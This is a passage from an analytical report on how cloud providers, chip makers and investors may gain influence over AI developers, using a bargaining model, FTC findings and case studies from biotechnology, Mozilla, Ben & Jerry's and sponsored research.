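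Chip makers have begun to finance their customers too. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, less than half of the roughly $250 billion it had considered, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). Gizmodo reported that OpenAI committed to using Nvidia's chips there. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, acknowledged that some would call this circular financing but argued that demand was strong and "our risk is limited". Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) described the concern that a cash-rich company was supporting customers with heavy losses.

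Much of the public argument about these deals concerns a possible crash. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026), for instance, discusses the danger of a domino effect. Financial fragility is a separate problem from capture, but a guarantor that may have to pay a developer's debts has good reason to want a say in how the developer runs its business.

Announced sums can also exaggerate how much money has changed hands. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) separates signed contracts from letters of intent and from totals that analysts and journalists have added up. It classes Nvidia's proposed $100 billion investment in OpenAI as a letter of intent. That deal stalled in February 2026, and Nvidia then agreed to invest $30 billion. A non-binding promise can give a partner more influence than a completed investment, because the partner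 can still withdraw it and the developer may already have made plans that depend on the money.

### Distribution, licences and information

Cloud providers run catalogues from which their business customers can rent models from many developers. They also put partners' models into their own products, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's models in Bing. A developer gains customers who already have an account with the provider, and the provider often takes a share of the revenue. The provider can influence developers through its power to promote one model over another. At least one developer in the FTC study intended to prioritize deployment on cloud partners' platforms over its own service. Revenue sharing also gives the provider a direct interest in sales, including early sales of a model that the developer would rather test for longer. But a provider that hides a popular model from its customers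 may lose them to another cloud, so this channel gives providers the least influence over the developers with the best models.

A licence lets the partner use the developer's models, and sometimes the underlying code and training methods, in its own work. Several of the partnerships gave providers access to core technology, with rights to test or sell it in certain cases. One provider called its partnership a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. A partner with such a licence has less to lose in a dispute with the developer. Discussing what would happen if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The licence is less valuable if it excludes future models, since models soon become outdated, or if the people who understand the technology refuse to join the partner.

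Partners also learn things that competitors and ordinary investors do not. One provider saw weekly revenue trends and updates on its partner's customers. Another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" showing what AI infrastructure the industry would need in the years ahead, and at least one planned to train its own models on output from its partner's models. This information can strengthen a partner's position in a negotiation, because a supplier that knows when the developer will run short of cash can time its requests. It also helps the partner compete. The FTC noted that all three providers build AI models of their own, and one recorded that its partner felt a "competitive threat" from it. Confidentiality clauses and separate teams can restrict who uses the information, but engineers who have already seen it cannot easily disregard it.

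### Employees and shared outlook

Employees of a private developer often own shares that they cannot sell on a stock exchange, so the company occasionally arranges for investors to buy some of them. A partner that plans to buy these shares, or whose support keeps their price high, can therefore affect the savings of hundreds of employees. If a dispute threatens the sale, employees have a reason to urge the board to settle it. OpenAI's staff may have had this reason, among others, when they pressed for Altman's return in 2023. A stock-market listing weakens this channel by letting employees sell to anyone, but their wealth then depends on a share price that can fall when investors fear that a major partner will leave.

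A partner can also offer the developer's staff jobs. Few people know how to train the largest models, and one company told the FTC that only a few groups in the world understood the methods. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon each made a deal with a smaller AI company and gave its chief executive a senior post. The possibility of such an offer weakens a board's position even if nobody leaves, because a board that refuses the partner's wishes could lose the team it needs to carry out its own plans. The threat is strongest when the partner already has a licence to the developer's technology and the computers to run it. It is weaker when employees chose the developer for its purpose and distrust the partner.

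A partner can also influence a developer without any threat, through a shared outlook. At least one of the partnerships allowed employees to work inside the other company, where they could spend most of their time developing products together, and one company called these exchanges "the primary vehicle" for sharing knowledge of its technology. Engineers who plan launches together for years may come to trust one another, much as the regulators Kwak describes trusted bankers. A developer's staff might start to see the partner's product calendar as the natural timetable for their own work. The influence can equally run from developer to partner. The FTC's documents show only that the two sides were in close contact, and nobody has shown that this contact changed what a developer's staff believed about safety.

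### Harms that the FTC called possible

The FTC's staff identified three "areas to watch", all about competition. The first was access to scarce inputs. A cloud provider might withhold computing power from developers other than its partner, or an exclusive contract might keep a rival cloud from winning a large customer. The partnerships might also concentrate skilled staff in a few firms. The staff had some evidence of scarcity, since one provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. They did not know whether the shortage had continued or how much the partnerships had contributed to it.

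The staff also worried that spending commitments, exclusivity and specialised chips could make it difficult for a developer to leave, even after the partnership had ended, and that confidential information might help providers build competing products. They wrote that these effects "could" or "might" follow and did not find that anyone had broken the law. They said that establishing harm would take a full study of the market and evidence from companies that had not received orders.

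Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, agreed with the report in part and dissented in part. In *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke considered the report's significance under the new Trump administration uncertain.

The report is strong evidence that partners had channels of influence, the third part of the five-part test for capture. It provides little evidence on the fifth part, whether a developer would have decided differently without that influence. The staff were studying competition, and a partner could harm competition or weaken the developer's safety policy without doing the other.

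### A simple bargaining model

Suppose a partner asks a developer to change a decision. The developer weighs what it would lose by refusing against what the decision is worth to it, and yields if

p × L > V

Here L is the developer's loss if the partner withdraws, p is the probability, as the developer sees it, that a refusal would lead the partner to withdraw, and V is the value the developer puts on keeping the decision. The partner has a calculation of its own. Let W be what withdrawing would cost the partner and G what it would lose by giving way. Its threat is credible only if

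W < G

A hypothetical developer gets all its compute from one cloud provider. The provider wants a model launched three months early, which would be worth $1 billion to it (G = 1). The developer values the three months of testing at $2 billion (V = 2). Losing the provider would cost the developer $20 billion in delays and lost sales.

Whether the provider would withdraw depends on what it could do with the empty data centres. Withdrawal costs it $0.6 billion if other customers are waiting and $4 billion if nobody else wants the capacity. With $1 billion at stake, the threat is credible only in the first case. The developer thinks the provider is probably bluffing, and puts the chance that customers are waiting at 25 per cent. But the developer's expected loss from refusing is still 0.25 × $20 billion, or $5 billion. That exceeds $2 billion, so it launches early.

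Now suppose that the developer divides its business equally among three providers, and only one of them wants the early launch. The other two could take over most of the work, so losing one would cost the developer $4 billion. Each provider has a third as much business to lose as before, so withdrawing would cost it about $0.2 billion if it can resell the capacity and $1.3 billion if it cannot. The threat is still credible only if it can resell. The developer's expected loss falls to $1 billion, and it keeps its three months of testing.

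Having three suppliers does not always protect a developer. If chips are scarce everywhere, the other two have no spare capacity when one withdraws, and the developer's loss rises to, say, $7 billion. The supplier threatening to withdraw can also be sure of finding another customer, so the developer must expect it to carry out the threat. Having several suppliers also does not help against a demand they all share, such as faster growth in the use of AI, if they are prepared to act together.

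| Invented case | Loss if partners withdraw, L | Chance of withdrawal, p | Expected loss, p × L | Developer's choice when V is $2 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| One provider | $20 billion | 25% | $5 billion | Launches early |
| Three providers, one of which objects | $4 billion | 25% | $1 billion | Keeps testing |
| Three providers in a severe shortage, one of which objects | $7 billion | 100% | $7 billion | Launches early |
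| Three providers acting together | $20 billion | 25% | $5 billion | Launches early |
| One provider that owns 15% of the developer | $20 billion | 0% | $0 | Keeps testing |

The last row shows that a provider can also depend on the developer. If withdrawal cut the developer's value by $20 billion, a provider with 15 per cent of the shares would lose $3 billion on its shares. Its total cost would be at least $3.6 billion, far more than the $1 billion it wanted from the early launch, so the developer could safely refuse. A large shareholding may thus give a provider more votes and information but make its threat to leave less believable.

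A developer can make threats too. It cannot credibly threaten to leave its only provider, because leaving would cost $20 billion to protect a decision worth $2 billion. If it has three providers, it could credibly threaten to move a third of its business gradually when a contract ends, at a cost of $1 billion. A provider that cannot resell the capacity would lose $1.3 billion by ignoring that threat, which is more than the early launch was worth.

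The FTC's documents suggest that some cloud providers would lose little from a break with their AI partner, while others would lose more. One provider reasoned that its spending on infrastructure carried limited risk, because it could use the capacity itself or sell it to others if its partner ran out of money. Another feared that if it waited for its own models to mature, it would "risk not participating" in developing the technology it needed. In a separate case, a provider's executives agreed that paying for their own models as well as the partner's made no sense, but a provider that stops building its own models becomes more dependent on its partner.

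A supplier has subtler options than withdrawing completely. It can deliver the next batch of chips late, charge more for them or stay out of the next funding round. These steps do the supplier little harm and are hard to distinguish from ordinary business, so a threat to take them may be credible when a threat to leave would not be. They work best for small requests. A developer might refuse to cut three months of testing but agree to cut a week, and then agree to cut another week on the next model.

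The model's weakest assumption is that the developer can assign a value, V, to its purpose. A board that considered a testing promise binding would set V so high that hardly any threat could succeed, while executives whose own wealth depended on the next funding round might set it low. If the developer comes to share its partner's outlook, V falls without any threat. Because p is the developer's own estimate, the developer may also yield to a threat that its partner never intended to make.

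### Where dependence is concentrated now

A 2026 study by Cen and colleagues gives some idea of which suppliers have the most influence in practice. The researchers started with 36 companies and laboratories that provide large AI models, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract relationships between organisations. Removing duplicates and rarely mentioned names left a network of 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links. Of 50 randomly chosen relationships that they checked by hand, 45 were correct on every point, one was partly wrong and four had sources that they could no longer check.

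The concentration of links can be measured with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use for market shares. The index is the sum of the squares of each organisation's share of the total, and dividing 1 by it gives the number of equally sized organisations that would produce the same result. Among the 740 companies in computing and hardware, links were as concentrated as they would be with about 18 equal companies. The equivalent figure was about 28 among the 1,204 companies dealing in models and about 38 among the 559 dealing in data. Nvidia also connected otherwise separate parts of the computing network far more than any other company, with 165 links across clusters against 48 for its competitor AMD.

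These figures count reported relationships, not money. A contract worth $100 billion can count for no more than a minor supply agreement, and famous companies attract more press coverage. Cen and colleagues think that shares based on revenue would probably show even more concentration. They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The share of links held by the top tenth of companies has grown since late 2023, but so has the equivalent number of equal companies, which suggests that links are spreading out.

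The network also shows why using several cloud providers may protect a developer less than it appears to. Cen and colleagues ranked companies by who supplies whom, and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC came out furthest upstream. A developer that rents from three clouds may depend on the same chip designer or the same factories for all three. Google's and Amazon's own chips offer an alternative to Nvidia's, but they tie the developer to the cloud that owns them. Close financial links have also lasted, with Microsoft and OpenAI appearing together as investor and recipient in all 48 months studied.

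Contracts give a more direct measure of dependence. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic, according to the amended filing for its stock-market listing, is committed to spending at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. By the same index, this split is equivalent to having between two and three equal suppliers. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, so leaving would be expensive. But it pays only as the providers deliver, so they cannot cut Anthropic off and still collect payment.

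Developers' share prices make them dependent on investors in a different way. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, worked backwards from the prices investors had paid, $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May, to the revenue that would justify them. In its main version the calculation is

P = Σ R(t)m(t)/(1 + r)^t + R(10)m(10)(1 + g)/[(r − g)(1 + r)^10]

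P is the price of the whole company, R(t) its revenue in year t, m(t) the fraction of revenue left as cash after all costs and investment, r the annual return investors require, and g the growth rate after ten years. The sum covers years one to ten, and the last term covers all later years. The two companies would together need annual revenue of $2.79 trillion in year ten if investors require a 15 per cent return, cash margins rise to 25 per cent, and growth is 2 per cent after that. They would need $733 billion with a 10 per cent return and a 40 per cent margin.

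In the more demanding case, about three-quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn after the tenth year. Meanwhile, each company has to pay for chips and data centres. Peterson cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had projected it would spend $278 billion more than it took in from 2026 to 2030. A developer in that position must keep persuading investors that it will earn large profits many years from now, and anyone who can afford a large part of the next funding round has considerable influence over the developer. Peterson observes that investors that also sell compute have an additional advantage, because they may profit from the developer's spending as well as from its shares.

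Suppliers have come to depend on developers too. On 8 October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the roughly $70 billion that had been circulating among investors. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recorded that shares in OpenAI's suppliers fell that day, with the cloud company CoreWeave down 8 per cent, Oracle 6 per cent and Nvidia 3 per cent. The newsletter cautions that the timing doesn't prove the report caused the falls. If it did, the differences suggest that OpenAI has less influence over Nvidia, which can sell its chips to almost anyone, than over cloud companies that have built data centres with OpenAI in mind.

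## What happened to other mission-led or research firms that depended on a larger partner?

Small biotechnology firms resemble AI developers more closely than most companies do. They spend heavily on research for years before they have much to sell, and many are funded by large drug companies that want to sell the result. Their contract, called an alliance, settles who pays for the research and who decides what happens to it. Economists have collected hundreds of these contracts, including many that never led to a public dispute, so the evidence isn't limited to scandals.

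### Biotechnology firms short of money

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued in 1994 that a research firm and its larger partner will give control to whichever of them can make the project more valuable, as long as the research firm has enough money to pay for control. Suppose a drug project would be worth $100 million under the research firm's control and $80 million under the partner's. The partner would receive $40 million in the first case and $60 million in the second. Both would gain if the research firm kept control and paid the partner $30 million. But a research firm with only $5 million can't pay enough, so the partner takes control and the project is worth $20 million less. Promising the partner a larger share of future sales only partly solves the problem, because it gives the research firm less reason to work hard.

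Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, tested this theory on 200 alliances that biotechnology firms signed between 1980 and 1995. They counted how many of 25 control rights went to the company providing the money. These included the right to manage clinical trials, to own patents and to sit on the research firm's board. As the theory predicts, research firms with more money tended to keep more rights. The correlation between a research firm's cash and the number of rights its partner obtained was −0.21 (reported in the paper's supplemental materials).

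The effect was statistically clear but small. In regressions that controlled for patents and the state of the stock market, an extra $100 million of shareholders' equity (a firm's assets minus its debts) was associated with about one fewer right for the partner. Few of the firms had close to that much. Repligen, which was developing a treatment for inflammation, had total assets of $41 million, well above the average. The estimates imply that it would have given up only about a third of a right more if it had owned nothing. The regressions explained about a twentieth of the variation between contracts, so control depended mostly on other factors.

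A simple count gives every right equal weight, although some matter far more than others. For each of the other rights, at least 86 per cent of the alliances that gave it to the financing company also let the company shelve projects. Most of the company's influence lay outside the boardroom. Of the alliances that let it shelve projects, 82 per cent also let it market the product alone and 56 per cent let it manage the clinical trials, but only 20 per cent gave it a board seat.

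Among research firms with little money, those with more patents related to the alliance gave up more rights, while among richer firms, those with more patents gave up fewer. Lerner and Merges thought this raised doubts about whether the two sides design alliances to maximise their joint value. One possible explanation is that partners want more control over good technology, and a firm without money cannot refuse.

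Lerner also studied individual firms through internal documents and interviews. ALZA, which developed ways of delivering drugs, had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned when it made a deal with the Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy in January 1978. Ciba-Geigy obtained eight of the eleven board seats, 80 per cent of the votes, the power to block ALZA's other alliances, and the right to license and manufacture any ALZA product, present or future. Even with almost complete legal control, Ciba-Geigy did not control the research. ALZA's researchers went around Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions, and in November 1981 the frustrated Swiss company agreed to end the alliance and sell back its shares.

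ImmuLogic, an allergy-drug developer, avoided ALZA's position by raising money before making an alliance. Its managers feared that a drug company would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic had nearly run out of cash, and then demand concessions. They listed the firm on the stock market in May 1991. That December they announced an alliance with Marion Merrell Dow that gave ImmuLogic an equal role in planning American marketing. Firms can also accept less money in return for more control. In its 1992 alliance with Eli Lilly, Repligen kept the manufacturing rights and accepted a royalty of 5 per cent of the sales price, which was lower than the two companies had first envisaged.

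Evidence from biotechnology suggests that research firms give up control when they are short of money. *Do equity financing cycles matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003) compared 200 alliances from 1980 to 1995. Those from lean periods, when investors were unwilling to buy biotechnology shares, were more likely to give the larger company most of the control and were significantly less successful. According to The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*, these alliances were less likely to lead to a drug that American regulators approved. The firms were also disproportionately likely to renegotiate the contracts if the market later improved. An earlier version of the study (Lerner and Tsai, 2000) found the poor results among lean-period deals that gave the partner most of the control, as Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts.

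Another possible explanation for these results is that lean years push firms with weak projects into alliances, and weak projects fail whoever controls them. That alone wouldn't easily explain why better markets led firms to renegotiate. Financing companies also have legitimate reasons to want control. Lerner and Malmendier studied 584 biotechnology research agreements and found that financing companies obtained rights to end the project and keep broad intellectual property when nobody could specify a lead product in advance. In such cases a contract can't specify exactly what the researchers should do, and a right to end the project discourages them from spending the money on something else. A partner can also help a firm raise money elsewhere. Nicholson, Danzon and McCullough, in *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality*, found that investors valued biotechnology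 companies substantially more highly after their first alliance.

The alliances are examples of contractual control, and the renegotiations are good evidence that a shortage of money caused some of it. But the alliances don't pass the five-part test for capture, because most biotechnology firms had promised investors a profit and had recorded no public purpose that their partners could divert them from.

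AI developers need far more capital than biotechnology firms. Anthropic's cloud commitments alone are several thousand times Repligen's total assets. A biotechnology firm could also approach dozens of drug companies or wait for the stock market to recover, while a leading AI developer has only a few possible compute suppliers. Regulators must approve a drug before anyone sells it, which limits the harm a hasty partner can do. The United States has no comparable approval process for AI models.

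### Mozilla and Google

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, has depended on a single partner for most of its income for many years. Its nonprofit parent, the Mozilla Foundation, set out in 2003 to preserve choice and innovation on the internet. Google has paid Mozilla since 2004 to be the default search engine in Firefox, except for a period when Yahoo had that position in the United States. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90 per cent of the company's revenue and that about 85 per cent of that came from Google. Google has also competed with Firefox since 2008, when it released its Chrome browser.

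In 2014 Mozilla switched from Google to Yahoo, signing a five-year agreement that reportedly guaranteed it $375 million a year. The contract also reportedly let Mozilla leave and still collect the money if a buyer it disliked took over Yahoo. Mozilla ended the agreement in 2017, after the telecoms company Verizon bought Yahoo, and went back to Google. Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's long-time leader, later testified that Yahoo's search had been a poor experience for Firefox users.

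Privacy is an obvious place to look for capture, since Google earns most of its money from advertising and Mozilla's manifesto calls privacy and security fundamental. In February 2013 Mozilla announced that Firefox would block cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites, if they came from sites the user had not visited. Advertisers protested, and within months Mozilla postponed the change. It never introduced it in that form. The reversal is weak evidence of Google's influence, because the whole advertising industry objected, not just Google, and Mozilla gave a technical reason: the method blocked some harmless cookies and let through some harmful ones. In 2019 Firefox began blocking known tracking cookies by default for all its users, which Chrome did not do, even though Google was again Mozilla's main source of income.

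Mozilla has also taken Google's side. In 2024, after a judge ruled that Google had used payments for default search positions to maintain an illegal monopoly, the US Justice Department asked the court to ban them. Mozilla, an organisation devoted to choice on the internet, argued against a complete ban. Its chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, warned that Firefox might not survive without the money. In September 2025 the judge prohibited exclusive contracts but let the payments continue, partly because a ban would harm the companies that received them.

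Mozilla's case meets the test's criteria for a recorded purpose, a divergent interest and a channel of influence. It fails the test on the privacy decisions because Mozilla eventually acted against Google. Mozilla's position on the payments suited Google, but Google need not have asked for it. An organisation that gets about three-quarters of its revenue from one source will usually defend that source. Defending the payments is mission drift if it harms the open web, though Mozilla would say that losing an independent browser would harm the web more.

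Other search companies might replace part of the hundreds of millions of dollars Firefox needs each year, but the tens of billions a leading AI developer needs are much harder to replace. Someone who thinks Firefox has become too friendly to advertisers can also install another browser in a few minutes, while a badly tested AI model may harm people who never chose to use it.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

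Ben & Jerry's had a formal protection against Unilever that Mozilla lacked against Google. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, the two companies agreed that an independent board would keep control of Ben & Jerry's social mission. Fried and Reiter named the risk posed by mission guardians after Ben & Jerry's, but the company's recent history also shows how an owner can overcome such guardians.

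The arrangement broke down in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in what it called "Occupied Palestinian Territory". Some American investors objected, including Nelson Peltz, whose firm now owns about 3.7 per cent of The Magnum Ice Cream Company, Unilever's successor as owner. The independent board could decide what the mission required, but Unilever owned the business and responded by selling the local operation to a licensee, according to RTTNews' *Ben & Jerry's dispute escalates as three independent board members are removed*. The board fought the sale in court, but in December 2022 it accepted a settlement that kept the ice cream on sale throughout Israel and the West Bank, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*.

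In 2024 Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors sued Unilever, accusing it of blocking statements about Gaza, among other things. Unilever separated its ice-cream business into Magnum in December 2025 and kept 19.9 per cent, according to ARY News' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Around the same time, new rules limited directors to nine years, including years already served, which forced out three of them, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January 2026, six of the eight board members had stepped down, and Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) noted that the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

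The former directors call this a purge. The owners say they followed the original merger agreement and its accompanying rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). In August 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. The claims of political censorship were among those dismissed. The two claims that survived in full concern missed payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

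Days later the company named three new directors and signalled that it would replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, its charitable arm. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, reports that Ben Cohen, one of the founders, thought the appointments were improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement. In September Magnum filed its own claims against Mittal. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) lists accusations that she abused colleagues, appointed friends to the board and directed about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Mittal's lawyer called the filing an attempt to intimidate her because of her advocacy for Palestinian rights. If the accusations about money are true, the owner had a good reason, unrelated to silencing the company, to want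 new directors.

By December 2026 the board and the foundation were still suing Magnum. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reports that the foundation said it would close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding, which Magnum called a "mischaracterization". Jerry Greenfield, the other founder, had resigned in protest in September 2025. Sales were growing by about 9 per cent a year. The chief executive, the Unilever veteran Jochanan Senf, had spoken publicly about democracy and the American midterm elections, and the company was supporting refugees in Britain. But in June *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported Cohen's complaint that Magnum stops the brand from criticising President Trump. Magnum says Ben & Jerry's remains a bold voice for social justice.

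The dispute over Ben & Jerry's sales in the West Bank comes close to passing all five parts of the test. The agreement of 2000 made the board responsible for the social mission. Unilever had investors to satisfy, and owning the company gave it a channel of influence. Sales continued against the board's stated wishes, which is hard to explain except by Unilever's action. It is less clear that this went against the company's recorded purpose, because the agreement left Unilever to run the business, and the two sides disagreed about whether where to sell ice cream was a business decision or part of the mission. An AI company and its commercial partner could have the same disagreement over a release date.

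It is harder to tell whether the owners have lastingly redirected Ben & Jerry's. Replacing most of a board is more serious than any single veto because it can change hundreds of later decisions. The new directors might still prove independent, and the best evidence of that would be a decision that costs Magnum money. The court's ruling doesn't settle the question, because an owner can divert a company from its purpose without breaking a contract.

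Ben & Jerry's, which has more than $1 billion in annual revenue, had little need for Unilever's capital. Unilever's power came from owning the brand. A subsidiary also cannot replace its owner unless the owner agrees to sell. In this respect Ben & Jerry's is more like Google DeepMind than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have several large investors. The stakes for the public were mostly political and symbolic, and people who disliked the outcome could switch to another brand.

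### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and Vertex

A company's interests can also fit a mission well. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, wanted treatments for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease too rare to attract much investment from drug companies. Starting in the late 1990s, it paid a small company, Aurora Biosciences, to look for drugs that would correct the faulty protein behind the disease. Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora in 2001 and continued the work. The foundation eventually contributed about $150 million in return for a royalty on any resulting drugs.

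The first of these drugs, Kalydeco, reached American patients in 2012. It helped only the roughly 4 per cent of patients with certain mutations, but a later combination, Trikafta, suited about 90 per cent. In 2014 the foundation sold its royalties for $3.3 billion, about 22 times its investment, and it has since spent heavily on research for the patients whom Vertex's drugs don't help. In this case the mission-led party funded the commercial one, the reverse of the usual arrangement, and paid for research that Vertex might otherwise have dropped.

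The two sides' interests diverged over price. Vertex charged about $300,000 a year for Kalydeco, and a group of doctors and researchers who worked on the disease wrote to the company to protest. Until 2014, the foundation earned a royalty on every sale, which gave it a motive to keep quiet, as critics pointed out. But it had reason to avoid a fight even without the royalty, because it needed Vertex to finish the next drugs. Patients could get those drugs nowhere else, and an open quarrel might have delayed them.

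This case meets the first three parts of the test on price, because the foundation had promised to help patients, stood to gain from high prices through its royalty, and depended on Vertex's work. Nobody has shown that the foundation changed its position on prices because of the royalty. It did achieve its central purpose of finding effective treatments.

The partnership worked partly because everyone could recognise success. Vertex could make money only from a drug that improved patients' health, and regulators checked the trial results before the company could sell it. An AI model, by contrast, can sell well without anyone knowing whether it has benefited humanity. The sums were also small enough for a charity's money to matter, and the foundation could pay other companies to work on the same disease. The main risk to the public was that patients would go without a good drug or pay too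 much for it, whereas an unsafe AI model could harm people far beyond its developer's customers.

### Newspapers and car makers

Newspaper coverage offers a way to measure influence that can't be seen in any single decision. Many newspapers depend partly on advertising, and an editor who leaves out a story seldom has to explain why. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie et al., 2021) examines how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Recalls suit this purpose because readers want to know if their brakes might fail, while the manufacturers that advertise would prefer as little attention as possible.

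Beattie and colleagues found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised more regularly in their pages over the previous two years. Reader interest would probably produce the opposite pattern, since manufacturers are likely to advertise most where many people drive their cars, and those readers should want more news of a recall. The pattern could still arise without any editor giving way if manufacturers stop advertising in newspapers that treat them harshly. But withdrawing advertising for that reason is itself a way to influence coverage, and other editors may notice. General Motors withdrew its advertising from the *Los Angeles Times* for about four months in 2005 after complaining about the paper's coverage.

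The study also found that competition from other newspapers for readers reduced the bias, while competition from websites for advertising increased it. This fits the bargaining model for AI developers, because a newspaper that is losing advertising to websites can less easily afford to lose a car maker's advertising as well. The finding also suggests that a newspaper has more reason to resist pressure from advertisers when its readers can find the story elsewhere.

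The recall study meets some parts of the five-part test better than any of the scandals do. The Society of Professional Journalists in the United States tells its members to deny advertisers favoured treatment, although its code is voluntary and is not any newspaper's charter. Car makers plainly wanted less coverage, and their spending gave them leverage over the papers. Comparing many manufacturers and newspapers is also a reasonable substitute for knowing what would have happened without the advertising. The study is weaker at showing that a decision changed, because the pattern cannot identify which editor dropped which story, or whether anyone at a car company asked. As with sponsored research, the influence is easier to detect in average coverage than in any one article.

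A newspaper needs much less capital than an AI developer and usually has many advertisers, so losing one seldom threatens its survival, yet the effect still appeared. A newspaper's failure to cover a recall can lead to deaths, but the regulator still publishes the recall and the manufacturer must still notify owners. If an AI developer leaves an unwelcome safety result out of a report, people outside the company may have no other way to learn of it.

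## What happens to research and audits when the interested party pays?

Scientists who reviewed the evidence on passive smoking between 1980 and 1995 disagreed about whether it harmed health. To find out why, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 of their reviews in *Why review articles on the health-effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*. Two trained assessors graded the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or the hypothesis being tested. Barnes and Bero also recorded which review authors had received money from tobacco companies or taken part in industry-sponsored activities.

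Thirty-nine of the reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with industry ties wrote 29 of them. The odds of reaching that conclusion were about 88 times as high for authors with such ties, after adjusting for the review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. None of those factors made a clear difference. If one in ten independent authors called passive smoking harmless, this estimate would imply that about nine in ten authors with industry ties did. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 16 to 477, but even the low end would imply about two in three.

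These authors could all read much the same published research, so differences in the evidence can't easily explain the gap. The money may not have changed anyone's mind, since tobacco companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write. That would make the scientists more honest, but a doctor reading the journals would still find more reassuring reviews than independent science would have produced.

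*Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* traces how a review of cot death commissioned by the cigarette maker Philip Morris changed between its first draft and publication. The first draft treated smoke in the home after birth as a risk in its own right. After the company's executives had commented, the published version questioned that risk and emphasised smoking during pregnancy. The change mattered to parents because estimates of the danger from second-hand smoke overlap considerably with those for putting babies to sleep on their fronts, a practice that a national campaign had warned against. The right of academics to approve their final text, which defenders of tobacco funding cite as a safeguard, gives little protection when the author accepts the sponsor's suggestions.

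American lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* uses them to show that lawyers and executives often decided which studies to fund. Law firms paid for research on genetics, stress and low-protein diets as possible alternative causes of smokers' illnesses. But an interested party can also be right. When the industry attacked the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke, some of its criticisms were valid and the agency improved its report, though the volume of comments probably also delayed it.

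### Drug trials and the choice of question

Tobacco companies were defending a product that kills many of its users. Drug companies are a harder test of whether sponsorship biases research, because many of their products work and regulators inspect their trials closely. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four co-authors, including Bero, updated Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review of 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with those funded by other sources.

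Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies reported good results and half drew favourable conclusions, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 64 and 67 per cent. Only four papers had usable data on side effects, and the data were too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

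Cochrane found no sign that careless trials explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they did better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). Companies can afford to supervise trials closely, and they expect regulators to look for mistakes.

Bias can enter before a trial begins. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the framing of the question first among the ways a sponsor can influence the result. One example is the choice of comparator, the treatment researchers test a drug against. A trial may show that a new painkiller works better than a placebo without showing whether it works better than ibuprofen. An AI developer that commissions a safety study could similarly bias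 it, even if every reported figure is accurate, by comparing its new model with its own previous model instead of with the safest competing model.

Sponsors can also influence a study after the data are collected, by leaving unwelcome results unpublished or describing weak ones generously. In sponsored studies, the conclusions matched the results 83% as often as in independent studies.

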